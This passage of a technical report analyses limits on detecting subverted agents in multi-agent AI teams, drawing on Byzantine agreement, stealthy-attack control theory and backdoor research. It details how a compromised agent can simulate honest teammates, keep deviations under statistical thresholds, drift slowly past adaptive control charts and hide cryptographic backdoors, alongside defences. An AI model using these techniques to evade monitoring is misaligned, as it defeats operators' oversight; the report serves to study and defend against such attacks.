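A0 – B0 – C0 – A1 – B1 – C1 – (back to A0)
```

No program in the ring misbehaves, and each has one neighbour of each of the other two types, as it would in a triangle.

- B0 and C0 receive what they would receive in a triangle where A is a traitor who simulates the other four. Both hold 0, so C0 must answer 0.
- A1 and B1 could be in a triangle where C is the traitor. Both hold 1, so A1 must answer 1.
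- C0 and A1 could be in a triangle where B is the traitor, so they must give the same answer.

These three requirements contradict each other, so no such programs exist. Like node 2 in the line, the traitor runs copies of honest programs and passes on their messages. The ring argument also covers programs that use random numbers. At least one of the three requirements fails in every run of the ring, so their probabilities of failure add up to at least one. Any set of programs must therefore fail at least a third of the time in one of the three situations.

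Learned agents rarely need to agree exactly, but the limit also applies to approximate agreement. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" proves this for a version that requires only that loyal lieutenants attack within ten minutes of each other and of the time ordered by a loyal commander. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, the commander could use 1:00 as a code for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant who received a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who received 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant who received a time in between would follow the other's decision, or retreat if the other had not decided. This would achieve exact agreement, which is impossible with three generals and one traitor.

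The one-third condition depends on a traitor's ability to tell different members different things. With four generals and one traitor, the lieutenants can compare what they received and take a majority. If everyone hears the same broadcast, there is nothing to compare, which is why the linear theory has no one-third condition. Like the generals, language models that exchange private messages can tell different members different things, but those that write to a shared transcript cannot.

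### What the attacker needs

A perfect simulation requires an exact copy of the honest policy, enough computation to run it and a world that the monitor would find believable. For an averaging node, the copy is a row of weights. In a language-model team, a copy may be easy to get because the members often share a model and differ only in their instructions. A subverted agent may not need separate copies, since it could generate what it would have written if its teammate had found something else. How closely a model can imitate itself this way is an empirical question, and any difference from the honest distribution gives the monitor something to detect.

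How much computation the attack takes depends on what lies beyond the cut. Simulating one teammate roughly doubles node 2's work. Simulating ten, each with its own tools, could slow its replies enough for an operator to notice. The attacker also has to make up those tools' results. A monitor may be able to check a made-up web page or test log easily if it can look at the original, though a made-up opinion is difficult to check.

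### Ways to break the simulation

**A second path.** If node 3 can also reach node 1 without going through node 2, then node 2's report may conflict with what node 1 receives from node 3. In Dolev's algorithm, with 2t+1 separate routes and at most t faulty relays, the receiver accepts a value once t+1 routes agree on it. Each relay also adds the name of the neighbour that sent it the message. A faulty relay can omit its own name from a forged message, but the next honest relay adds it, so every forged copy carries the name of at least one faulty relay. Like the majority vote among three relays, this method needs exact copies, so language models that summarise messages would also have to pass on the original text.

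Many language-model teams send messages in only one direction, which changes the conditions for agreement. Tseng and Vaidya (2012) report in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that the one-third condition is still necessary but connectivity greater than 2f is not. Four fully connected agents, for example, can agree among themselves despite one traitor, and any three of them can pass the result to a fifth agent, which takes the majority. The fifth agent never replies, so the directed graph has connectivity zero by the usual definition, but agreement is still possible because enough separate routes lead to the fifth agent.

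**Signed messages.** If node 3 signs its messages with a secret key, node 2 can no longer act as if node 3 had written something else, because node 2 can't produce the signature. The ring construction also fails, because the traitor would need the keys of the programs it simulates. Lamport and his co-authors show that, with signatures, three generals can cope with one traitor, and agreement is possible with any number of traitors as long as the loyal generals can reach each other through loyal generals. If a traitorous commander signs two conflicting orders, both lieutenants can exchange them, which reveals the attack and proves who was responsible.

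But a signature doesn't stop node 2 from withholding messages. Node 1 may notice that messages are missing, especially if they are numbered, but it can't tell whether node 2 dropped them or node 3 never sent them. Teams of language models would also have to change how they work, because node 2 normally sends a summary and node 3's signature covers only node 3's own words. The rule about conflicting orders is harder to apply too, because an honest agent may have good reasons to write different things to a programmer and a reviewer.

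**Changing the layout.** An attacker that simulates the wrong team may be detected, so the defender can try to change the network faster than the attacker can follow. *Strategic Topology Switching for Security–Part II* (Mao, Akyol and Zhang, 2017) studies agents that have a position and a velocity and adjust to their neighbours by linear rules. The attacker uses the zero dynamics of the network and can start at any time. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for detecting the attack, based on which layouts the defender switches between and which agents it monitors. The defender doesn't need to know when the attack starts or how many agents misbehave. But it must choose the switching times carefully, because badly timed changes could stop an honest team from reaching consensus.

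An attacker who knows about the switching can adapt. Mao, Jafarnejadsani and colleagues (2019), in *Novel Stealthy Attack and Defense Strategies for Networked Control Systems*, consider two such attackers. The first pauses before each switch, works out the new layout and then resumes. The second secretly alters the links so that the original attack still works. They report that their switching method can detect the first by monitoring one agent and the second by monitoring two. The key assumption is that the attacker needs some time to infer a layout it hasn't seen before. The defender programs a fixed, repeating order in advance, because random switching would require sending out layout information that an attacker could falsify. But the attacker remembers each layout it has inferred, so a repeating order should leave it less to learn over time.

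These results put no limit on the number of subverted agents, but they don't contradict the limit based on cuts, because they consider different attacks. The attackers in these results inject signals calculated from a model of the whole network, and that model goes out of date at each switch. To cancel whatever reaches it, a node on a cut needs only its own weights, and it presumably learns about its own new links at once. If node 2 stays between nodes 1 and 3 in every layout, the simulation argument still applies whenever node 2 knows enough about what lies behind it. Switching should therefore help most when it sometimes gives the monitor a route around the suspect. An operator of a language-model team could easily arrange this by changing who writes to whom, although no theorem covers that case.

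**Questions with known answers.** An operator can also detect misreporting by adding documents with known contents to the pile that node 3 reads. Node 2 can report these correctly if it recognises them. If it doesn't, any document it misreports might be one the operator can check. If one document in twenty is planted, a node that misreports everything has about a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 documents undetected, while one that misreports a tenth of them, chosen at random, has about a 61% chance. These figures assume that honest agents never make mistakes. If they do, the operator must allow some errors, and the attacker can hide its misreports among them.

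Unlike the test signals that didn't help in linear networks, planted documents rule out some of the attacker's imagined starting points, because their answers are known. Prior knowledge of the starting state did the same for linear detectors.

### Stars, chains and complete graphs

How much the cut-based limit matters depends on the layout of the team. The table gives the most that any method could guarantee to every member, if members see only their own messages:

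| Layout | Smallest vertex cut | Subverted agents that every member can detect, at most | Subverted agents that every member can identify, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, chain or hierarchy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Complete graph | None | No limit from cuts | No limit from cuts |

In a star, the hub can give each outer agent a different account of all the others. In a chain of ten agents, each of the eight in the middle can mislead the agents on one side about everything that happened on the other. A manager in a hierarchy can likewise invent its subordinates' reports. Language models are commonly organised in these ways, so the limit matters in practice. A complete graph has no cut, but it does not guarantee safety, because the one-third condition still applies if the agents use private channels, and nobody can check what only one agent has observed.

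An operator who records every message is better placed to detect misbehavior than any member. In the contract example, the log would contain both node 3's message about the penalty clause and node 2's report that leaves it out. The simulation argument no longer applies, because it needs the real node 3's messages to disappear. The operator still has to decide whether an honest summary could have left out the clause, which depends on node 2's policy, not on the graph. So the cut-based limit matters mainly for operators who can't read everything they record and for teams whose members must protect themselves, such as agents that belong to different companies.

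### Lying about a new observation at every step

Even a complete log doesn't help against an agent that lies about what only it has seen. In the linear theory, such a lie does limited harm because each agent's only private value is its initial one.

A learned agent usually receives new private information at every step, such as a camera image, a search result or the output of a program. It can replace each observation with an invented one and then follow the honest policy exactly. Its teammates and the operator see an honest run in which the agent observed something else. The following calculation, which is new, shows what this does to an averaging network. Let each node add its latest private observation to the average:

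```
x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t)
```

This has the same form as the earlier model of misbehaviour, but an addition no longer proves misbehaviour, because honest nodes make additions too. Suppose node 2 in the three-node line reports 1 more than it observes at every step. Its weight in the consensus is 3/7, so the first lie moves the common level by 3/7, and 100 lies move it by about 43. If an observation of any size is believable, the harm has no limit. If the team discounts its old values by a tenth at each step, the shift levels off at about 4.3, ten times the effect of a single lie.

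In a learned team, a single lie can also do more damage than these weights suggest. If only one agent can access the test machine and it falsely reports that all tests passed, the others may release the software based on that report alone. The agent can report honestly for months and lie only when it matters.

Agreement protocols can't repair this. Lamport et al. note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their algorithms can only make every processor use the same ones. They advise measuring anything important with several devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. For a learned team, this means giving two agents access to the same source, so that an invented observation can conflict with a real one. If only one agent can observe a source, the monitor has to rely on statistics. Node 2 will stand out if its reports average 0.9 over hundreds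 of steps when honest observations average 0.5, so a careful attacker has to keep its exaggeration within the normal variation.

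## Nonlinear and noisy systems and the harm that fits under a detection threshold

How far an agent can exaggerate within the normal variation depends on how well a test can distinguish two probability distributions. When honest behaviour is random, the monitor has to tolerate some mismatch, so an attacker doesn't have to reproduce an honest run exactly. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, point out that the attacker can therefore alter signals within the range the monitor accepts as uncertainty.

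### Measuring how well an attack blends in

Let P be the probability distribution of the monitor's data when every node is honest, and Q the distribution under attack. A test can raise a false alarm under P or miss the attack under Q. If a monitor ignores the data and raises alarms at random, the probabilities of these two errors add up to one. Bai and colleagues call an attack *strictly stealthy* if no test can achieve a lower sum. This requires P and Q to be identical, as they were for node 1 in the three-node line.

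Most attacks fall short of this, and *total variation* (TV) measures by how much. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. An alarm is an event, so every possible test satisfies

```
P(false alarm) + P(missed attack) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)
```

*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) proves this bound and shows that one test reaches it. The test raises an alarm whenever the data are more probable under Q than under P.

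Total variation is hard to calculate for a long run, so researchers usually work with the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over data from the attack, of the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under Q than under P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two standard inequalities turn a KL divergence into a limit on total variation:

```
TV ≤ √(KL/2)             (Pinsker)
TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))      (Bretagnolle–Huber)
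```

Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter limit below about 1.6 nats and says nothing above 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit always stays below one.

By the *chain rule*, the KL divergence of a whole run is the sum of the divergences at each step. Each step's divergence takes the earlier data as given and averages over the histories that the attack produces. By the *data-processing inequality*, summarising or discarding data never increases the divergence, so a limit calculated for the complete log also applies to every monitor that sees only part of it.

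Control theorists define *ε-stealthy* in two ways. For Bai and colleagues, an attack is ε-stealthy if no monitor that keeps its detection probability above some fixed level can make its false-alarm probability shrink faster than e^(−εk) as the number of steps k grows. If long-run averages of the data settle down, the KL divergence per step is then at most ε in the long run. Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, use a stricter definition that limits how detectable the attack is in total instead of per step. Any detector's two error probabilities must always add up to at least 1 − ε. A total KL divergence of at most ln(1/(1 − ε²)) guarantees this.

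### An agent that deviates two times in a hundred

The following calculation is new, but it only uses these standard inequalities. Suppose an honest agent takes a certain action with probability 0.90 at every step and a subverted one with probability 0.88, and that the steps are independent. The KL divergence per step is

```
0.88 ln(0.88/0.90) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.10) ≈ 0.0021 nats
```

The last column of the table shows the errors of the best possible test, which counts how often the agent takes the action and is given both probabilities.

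| Steps | Total KL (nats) | TV at most | Sum of the two errors at least | Sum for the best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 4,000 | 8.4 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

After 100 steps, a monitor that accepts a 5% false-alarm rate must miss the attack at least 63% of the time. After 1,000 steps, the inequality does not rule out almost perfect detection, but the best test's false-alarm and miss rates still add up to 0.31. This agent is ε-stealthy with ε = 0.0021 under Bai and colleagues' definition however long it runs, although a few thousand steps are enough to expose it. It is not ε-stealthy for any ε below one under Khazraei and Pajic's definition, because the total divergence keeps growing.

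An attacker who knows how long the run will last can spread its deviations out. For small deviations, the divergence grows with the square of the deviation, so halving the deviation allows four times as many steps. To keep the total variation below 0.1, the agent in the example can change its probability by about 0.06/√T at each of T steps, which is about 0.6 altered actions in 100 steps, 6 in 10,000 and 60 in a million. A longer run therefore allows more altered actions in total, but they make up a smaller share of all actions.

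The honest policy's randomness determines how easy each deviation is to detect. Suppose an honest agent deletes a file with probability 0.001 and a subverted one does so with probability 0.021. This is also a change of two percentage points, but it produces about 0.044 nats per step, 21 times as much as in the first example. If an honest agent would never take an action, a single instance proves that the agent is not honest. An operator can therefore make sabotage easier to detect by training or restricting honest agents so that they almost never take dangerous actions.

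### A cap on harm that appears in the data

Total variation also limits how much damage a well-hidden attack can do, provided that the damage shows in the data the monitor records. Let the harm be a loss L between 0 and 1, computed from that data, and let the attack have total variation at most δ from honest behaviour. For any number s, "the loss exceeds s" is an event in the data, so by the definition of total variation the attack changes its probability by at most δ. The expected loss is the average of these probabilities as s runs from 0 to 1, so it also changes by at most δ.

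Intuitively, visible harm is itself a test for the attack. In the example, suppose a job fails if the agent takes the right action fewer than 90 times in 100. An honest agent then fails about 42% of the time and the subverted one about 67%. This 25-percentage-point increase is the largest the cap allows, because the job's failure cutoff is the same one the best test uses.

The cap applies to the average loss, which may not be enough protection if a single failure is very costly. An agent that behaves honestly in 99 runs out of 100 and destroys a database in the other has a total variation of at most 0.01 in each run. The monitor will detect the destruction only when it happens. If the loss can be as large as M instead of 1, the cap becomes Mδ. When the worst case costs $100 million, an attack with δ = 0.01 could therefore still add $1 million to the expected loss.

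Bai and colleagues derive a more specific cap for linear systems. Their attacker replaces the commands a controller sends to a machine but does not tamper with the sensors. The controller uses a Kalman filter, which estimates the machine's state by combining the model's prediction with each noisy measurement. Without an attack, the filter's residuals are independent and have a fixed normal distribution. An attack raises the KL divergence if it makes successive residuals correlated or changes their distribution at a given step. For many systems, the most harmful attack at a given level of stealth creates no correlation and only makes the residuals noisier.

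The harm is the mean squared error of the filter's predictions. For a system with one sensor, an attack with ε = 0.0021 can raise this error by at most about 9% of the honest residuals' variance. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 77%, and with ε = 0 it is zero, so a strictly stealthy attacker can do no harm by this measure. The 9% and 77% figures come from putting numbers into the paper's formula. The limit rises fastest near ε = 0, so an attacker gains the most harm from the first small loss of stealth. The best attack requires knowing the system's parameters and the command that the controller would have sent, but not the machine's current state.

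This result holds only because Bai and colleagues exclude systems with invariant zeros, which allow hidden motions, and measure harm through sensors that the attacker cannot tamper with. More recent work on optimal attacks still assumes a linear system. One example is *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026), which measures harm by the extra cost to a controller with a similar filter.

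### Unlimited harm behind falsified readings

There is no such cap on harm that never reaches the monitor. The agent that hid penalty clauses could leave a perfectly ordinary record while its team signed bad contracts. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, prove that a similar attack can do unlimited damage in a large class of nonlinear systems. In their model, the machine, which control engineers call the *plant*, moves from one state to the next by the rule

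```
x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)
```

Here x is the plant's state, u is the controller's command and w is normally distributed noise. The sensors add noise of their own, v, so their readings are

```
y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)
```

The functions f and h may be nonlinear, and the controller can follow almost any rule. The attacker can alter all the sensor readings before they reach the controller and the monitor.

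The theorem has two conditions. The *closed loop*, which is the plant together with its controller, must be *incrementally exponentially stable*, meaning that two runs with different starting states but the same noise converge at an exponential rate. The *open loop*, which is the plant without feedback, must be *incrementally unstable*. For every starting state, there must be another arbitrarily close to it such that the two runs drift arbitrarily far apart under the same commands and noise. A pendulum balanced upright is the standard example. A good controller keeps it upright from any nearby start, but without feedback a tiny difference in the starting angle soon becomes a large one.

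If both conditions hold, then for any amount of harm α and any ε > 0, however small, some attack is ε-stealthy for all time and eventually moves the plant at least α away from where it would have been. The attacker starts with a tiny offset s(0), and at every step it updates the offset and adds a(t) to the sensor readings:

```
s(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) − f(x(t) − s(t), u(t))
a(t)   = h(x(t) − s(t)) − h(x(t))
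```

The proof then has four steps.

1. The controller receives h(x − s) + v, the reading that would be correct if the state were x − s. Call this the fake state. Subtracting the offset's update from the plant's equation shows that the fake state obeys the same law as the plant. The monitor's data are therefore those of an honest run that started s(0) away from the true start.
2. Because the closed loop is stable, this fake run quickly approaches the run that would have happened without an attack. The differences shrink fast enough for the total KL divergence to stay below a constant times the square of s(0), however long the attack lasts.
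3. The real state and the fake state are two runs of the open-loop plant with the same commands and noise, and with starts that differ by s(0). Because the open loop is unstable, the gap between them grows past any limit.
4. The attacker makes s(0) as small as it likes to avoid detection, and waits longer for the damage.

The first step also leads to a shorter argument, new in this report, for why the attack stays hidden. The plant's noise makes the starting state uncertain. If each component of this noise has variance σ², shifting the start by s(0) produces a KL divergence of |s(0)|²/(2σ²). After that, the data follow the honest law, so by the data-processing inequality the divergence cannot increase. If the plant has noise of this kind, closed-loop stability is not needed to hide the attack. Stability keeps the fake run close to the run that would have happened without the attack, so a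 large gap between the real and fake states also means a large change in what happens to the plant.

Debt is a simple linear example. Suppose a team borrows about 1,000 euros per period, with a standard deviation of 100 euros. One agent reports the balance, the others pay off whatever it reports, and any unpaid remainder grows by 20% per period. The reporting agent leaves one euro out of its first report, then keeps hiding that euro and its interest. Its reports look exactly like those of an honest agent whose first balance was one euro lower. The total divergence is at most 0.00005 nats, so for any test based on the reports, the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.995. The hidden debt is about 9,100 euros after 50 periods and about 83 million after 100. If unpaid debt shrank by 20% per period instead, the hidden euro would dwindle, and the agent would have to keep hiding more debt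 to do any damage.

### What the attacker must know

In the basic version, the attacker knows f and h, and at every step it also knows the plant's exact state and the controller's command. Khazraei and Pajic also consider an attacker that has to estimate the state from the plant's own sensors or from sensors it has installed. This attacker must know the controller's rule but doesn't see its commands. The theorem then needs stronger stability conditions, and detectability depends on how accurate the estimate is. If the estimation error is fixed, the paper's limit on the KL divergence includes a term that grows at every step, so it guarantees little about very long attacks.

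An attacker needs to know less about a simpler plant. If the command is only an added term in the equation, the attacker doesn't need to know the command. If the whole plant is linear, the attacker doesn't need to know the state either, and can calculate the entire sequence of false readings in advance from the two matrices that describe the plant's motion and its sensors. The debt example is linear, so the reporting agent only needs to know the interest rate.

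Khazraei and Pajic note that in a system with no noise, a monitor could in theory detect any alteration of the readings. More noise generally helps the attacker, but an attacker that has to estimate the state from the same noisy sensors also gets a worse estimate.

### Simulated pendulums and a drone

Khazraei and Pajic's 2022 paper simulates a fixed-base inverted pendulum that the controller is supposed to keep within 60 degrees of upright. A standard detector checks the size of the residuals. Under attack, the pendulum left the safe range and fell over, but the distribution of the residuals did not change.

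The 2023 paper tests attacks on a pendulum on a moving cart, with two standard detectors set to a false-alarm rate of 0.002, and repeats the experiment 5,000 times. The first attack uses the linear method, which relies on an approximation that is accurate only near the upright position. By the time the pole had tilted 23 degrees, one detector's alarm rate was almost ten times its normal level. The linear attack therefore failed in this nonlinear system, for the same reason that a linear detector might fail there. The attack built from the true nonlinear equations avoids this problem. With this attack, a smaller starting offset made detection less likely but delayed the fall. An attacker with a poor estimate of the state ran a real risk of detection, and cutting the estimation error tenfold made the attack harder to detect.

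In the last simulation, a drone with twelve state variables hovered at a height of 10 metres. With a starting offset of 0.00001, the attack moved it 20 metres sideways in 50 seconds. The attacker could choose the direction by deciding which state variables to offset.

These experiments show that the construction works with realistic equations, but they test only two common detectors, so the claim about all detectors depends on the proof. All the simulated attackers also know the plant's equations, which would be harder to obtain for a real drone.

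Khazraei and colleagues extend the argument to controllers that use neural networks to interpret camera images. Their attacker replaces the images with ones that show the scene from a slightly different position. A car that steers by camera, for example, would seem to be in the centre of its lane when it isn't. In their analysis, an attacker can meet the conditions more easily if the plant diverges quickly without control and if the controller corrects errors quickly. The controller corrects the fake state while the real one drifts, so good control doesn't protect the system. Although the controller can be a learned network, the plant still has a known equation, and the attacker falsifies the network's input instead of replacing its policy.

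### Hidden motions in nonlinear systems

In the linear theory, the zero dynamics determine which attacks leave no trace. A nonlinear system has zero dynamics too. They are the motions that remain possible when the input keeps the output at exactly zero. Consider a small made-up system with two state variables, in which the monitor sees only the first:

```
x1(t+1) = x2(t) + u(t)
x2(t+1) = x2(t)²
```

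A subverted agent that chooses u = −x2 keeps x1 at zero, as in an honest run that starts with both variables at zero. Meanwhile x2 follows its own rule, and unlike in a linear system, whether this hidden motion grows or fades depends on where it starts. From 0.9, x2 falls to 0.81, then 0.66, and continues toward zero. From 1.1, it rises to 1.21, then 1.46, and passes 20 after five steps.

In a linear network, the zero dynamics describe attacks that imitate any honest run, but in a nonlinear system they describe only attacks that imitate a run whose output is zero. To imitate any other honest run, the attacker has to reproduce that run's output, which may allow quite different hidden motions. Khazraei and Pajic avoid this difficulty by comparing pairs of runs directly, so their conditions concern whether two runs converge or diverge.

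### Which conditions an operator could check

None of these papers tests its conditions on a team of learned agents. The table is an assessment of how an operator might do so.

| Condition | Reinforcement-learning team in a simulator | Team of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Honest behaviour is random | Repeat runs from the same start | The same |
| One agent controls every reading of some quantity | Read it off the design | Read it off the tools and permissions |
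| Uncorrected errors grow | Restart from two nearby states and replay the same actions | Try particular cases in a copy of the environment |
| The honest team forgets small differences in its start | Restart from nearby states with the same random numbers | No agreed measure of distance between prompts, and randomness is hard to hold fixed |
| A small change in the state changes the readings only slightly | Often plausible for physical quantities | Fails for text, where one word can reverse the meaning |

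Even in a simulator, tests cover only the states that someone tries, while the theorem's conditions cover all starting states and all inputs. Showing that a particular team is vulnerable is much easier than showing that it is safe. An operator who finds one quantity that a single agent reports, and that keeps growing unless the team corrects it, has good reason to worry, even without proving anything about other states. "Arbitrarily large" harm rarely makes literal sense for a software team, but the error only has to grow large enough to matter.

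The last two conditions matter less than they seem to. An attacker can't make a false sentence arbitrarily small the way it can shrink a starting offset, but the shorter argument above doesn't require small numbers. It requires a first lie that could easily have appeared in honest reports, followed by reports that respond to the team's actions as honest ones would. A language model can meet the first requirement by reporting a value from the normal range. It is harder to say whether the model can keep the story consistent over many steps, because it has to predict how the invented situation would have developed, and each prediction error adds to the divergence.

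The operator usually can't calculate the divergence, because it depends on Q, which only the attacker knows, and on P, which the operator of a learned team has to estimate. The limits on detection still hold, since they apply even to a monitor that knows both distributions, but it is hard for the operator to use them to guarantee that a particular team's hidden harm is small.

Even an inaccurate independent reading makes the problem much easier. In the debt example, suppose someone occasionally asks the bank for the balance and gets a figure with a standard error of 1,000 euros. This check could never find the missing euro, but after 44 periods the hidden debt exceeds 3,000 euros, more than three times the standard error. The attack is dangerous because the debt grows, but that growth also lets anyone with a source the attacker doesn't control detect it.

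## Imitation when there is no reference model

The operator of a learned team can only estimate how honest agents behave, so the monitor has to accept a wide range of behaviour as possibly honest, and an attacker can choose from that range.

### Every tolerated behaviour is a possible disguise

Let H be the honest class, written as a set of probability distributions over the monitor's data. Suppose the monitor's false-alarm rate must not exceed α for any distribution in H. If an attack gives the data the distribution Q, then

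```
P(alarm | attack) ≤ α + TV(Q, P)     for every P in H
```

This bound is a new derivation, but it follows directly from the definition of total variation. If Q belongs to H, the last term is zero for P = Q, and the attack raises an alarm no more often than an honest team might. A monitor can therefore detect an attack better than by chance only if Q lies outside H. Longer records don't change this, because Q describes the whole record.

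Suppose an operator accepts code reviewers that miss between 5% and 12% of bugs, because honest language models vary that much. A subverted reviewer can miss 12% and still be accepted. If the operator checks only the rate, the reviewer can also choose which bugs to miss.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a better reference helps a detector find *backdoors*. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger appears in its input. The attacker plants it by altering some of the training data. The weakest detector has the trained model and some clean samples. Stronger ones have the training data, then the exact honest distribution, and finally the attack's distribution as well.

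Even a detector with the training data and the exact honest distribution can't work against every attack. If the data can take infinitely many values, for each such detector there is an honest distribution and an attack against which it does no better than chance. With finitely many values, the detector needs a minimum number of samples. Suppose honest data are spread evenly over a trillion values, far fewer than text can take, and the attacker's data are spread evenly over a random half of them. The two look alike until values start to repeat. For an error rate of 5%, the paper's formula requires at least about a million samples.

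Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in particular cases, but only if its designers assume something about the attack. They also observe that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, so their false-alarm rates are unknown.

### Four substitutes for a reference model

An operator without a reference model can compare an agent with its own past, with its peers, with the results of its work, or with what researchers know about its internals. Each comparison narrows the honest class in a different way.

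An agent's old logs can reveal a change in its behavior. If an agent has always asked before deleting files and one day stops asking, the operator has a reason to investigate. Logs can't reveal a subversion that was there from the beginning, because the deviation is then part of the baseline. They are also of little use when the agent takes on a task it has never done before.

If several agents do the same job, the operator can compare them and look for one that behaves differently. This works even when conditions change, as long as they change for every agent. A new version of a tool, for example, should affect all the agents that use it. But if five of six agents read a web page with a planted instruction and follow it, the honest agent is the one that stands out. Honest agents may also behave differently from each other because they have different information.

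Task results reveal harm whatever method the attacker used, and the operator can use them without a theory of how an honest agent writes or reasons. Small amounts of sabotage take a long time to show up, though, as with the agent that deviated two times in a hundred. A bad result also doesn't show which agent was responsible. And because results cover only what the operator measured, a program can pass all its tests and still leak passwords.

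An operator who has the model can inspect its weights or record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers during a run. In principle, this could reveal a hidden aim before the agent acts on it. But the operator still has to know what an honest agent's weights or activations look like, so a reference is still missing. Inspecting weights also faces a cryptographic obstacle, described below.

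### Slow subversion in a team that keeps learning

Recordings go out of date if honest agents keep learning. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested what happens when the monitor updates its baseline to keep up. They simulated five agents running on GPT-4o mini, each with its own memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions in the simulation, ten had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent began with a different share of the answers and had to learn the rest by asking the other agents.

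At each step, the monitor gave every agent the same questions and condensed the differences between their answers into one number for the whole team. It tracked this number with a *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control. The chart calculates the number's average and standard deviation over a reference period, and raises an alarm when a new value is too many standard deviations from the average.

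The chart kept raising false alarms as the honest agents learned when its reference period was fixed at steps 100 to 300. Preventing the agents from replacing old answers stabilised the team's behaviour, but accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, or chance level. An adaptive chart, which always used the last 200 steps as its reference, avoided most of the false alarms.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent a *sleeper*. It behaved normally until step 400, then began answering some questions with a meaningless fixed phrase, eventually 75% of the time. In a fast attack, which reached that rate within ten steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. In a slow attack, which took 800 steps, the team's number drifted but mostly stayed within the chart's limits because they drifted with it. The honest agents' accuracy dropped sharply under the fast attack and then partly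 recovered, while under the slow attack it declined gradually and stayed low. In 100 repetitions with a simple function in place of the language model, the slow attack set off fewer alarms than the fast one at every threshold. At a threshold of five standard deviations, it looked almost the same as no attack.

For example, suppose an attacker raises the monitored number by 0.002 standard deviations per step. The average of the last 200 steps lags about 100 steps behind, so the attack puts the latest value only 0.2 standard deviations above that average. Over 5,000 steps, a chart with a threshold of three standard deviations would raise about 14 alarms by chance, and the attack would add about two more. By then the monitored number would have moved ten standard deviations from where it started.

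Helm and colleagues prove a general version. The attacker needs a certain total number of deviations to move the team by a given amount, but it can make the change within any one reference window as small as it likes by spreading them over more windows. The proof requires enough sleepers and a target below some ceiling. Helm and colleagues also assume that honest values of the monitored number are independent with a fixed distribution, which they concede was not true even in their own simulation. Methods that add up small deviations over time have the same problem if they also take their baseline from recent data.

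The paper conjectures that no monitor can both tolerate honest learning and detect every slow adversary. The honest-class condition implies this whenever honest learning could have produced the same record as the adversary. But the simulation doesn't show that slow subversion always looks like learning. A text search would have found the sleeper's fixed phrase immediately. And since 40 of the 50 correct answers never changed, a monitor with access to them could have checked the agents against those instead of against their own recent answers, which a slow attack can shift.

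### Triggers that never come up in testing

A sleeper can also wait for a rare event, and until then behave exactly like an honest agent. Suppose the event occurs by chance in one episode out of 10,000. The probability of seeing it at least once in n test episodes is

```
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n
```

If the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 episodes, the chance of detecting the bad behaviour at least once is about 10% in a test of 1,000 episodes and 63% in a test of 10,000. To reach 95%, the operator needs about 30,000 episodes, or about 60,000 if the monitor detects the bad behaviour only half the time it occurs. A team that then runs for a million episodes will meet the trigger about 100 times, so a test with 3% as many episodes as the real work is barely adequate.

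Operators can do better if they can guess what the trigger might be, because they can then make likely triggers much more common in tests than in ordinary use. For example, they can change the clock, pretend that testing is over, or give the agent a fake password. This fails against an attacker who picks a secret trigger at random. If the trigger is a sequence of six words from a list of 2,000, there are about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. A billion test episodes, each with one random sequence, would have about a one in 64 billion chance of including the right one. In a team, the attacker can deliver the trigger through anything the agent reads, such as a web page or a message from another agent.

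### Backdoors that no feasible inspection finds

Cryptography also limits how well an operator who has the model's weights can find such a trigger by inspecting them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for deciding on loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any rejected application approved by making tiny changes, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount. "Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can tell the program from an honestly trained one, though a detector with unlimited computing time might.

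The most general construction uses digital signatures. The company adds a check to the program. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a signature, and it overrides the normal decision if the signature is valid. Without the company's secret key, no efficient method can find an application on which the honest and altered programs differ. The construction works for any model and requires only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of cryptography depends on them. The theorem covers users who can only query the program. Someone who reads the code might notice the signature check but would still not find an input that triggers it.

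A second theorem covers users who see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

```
h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )
```

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and then trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ so that each product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Each cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the network gives the opposite answer. The attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers and can follow the prescribed training procedure and data.

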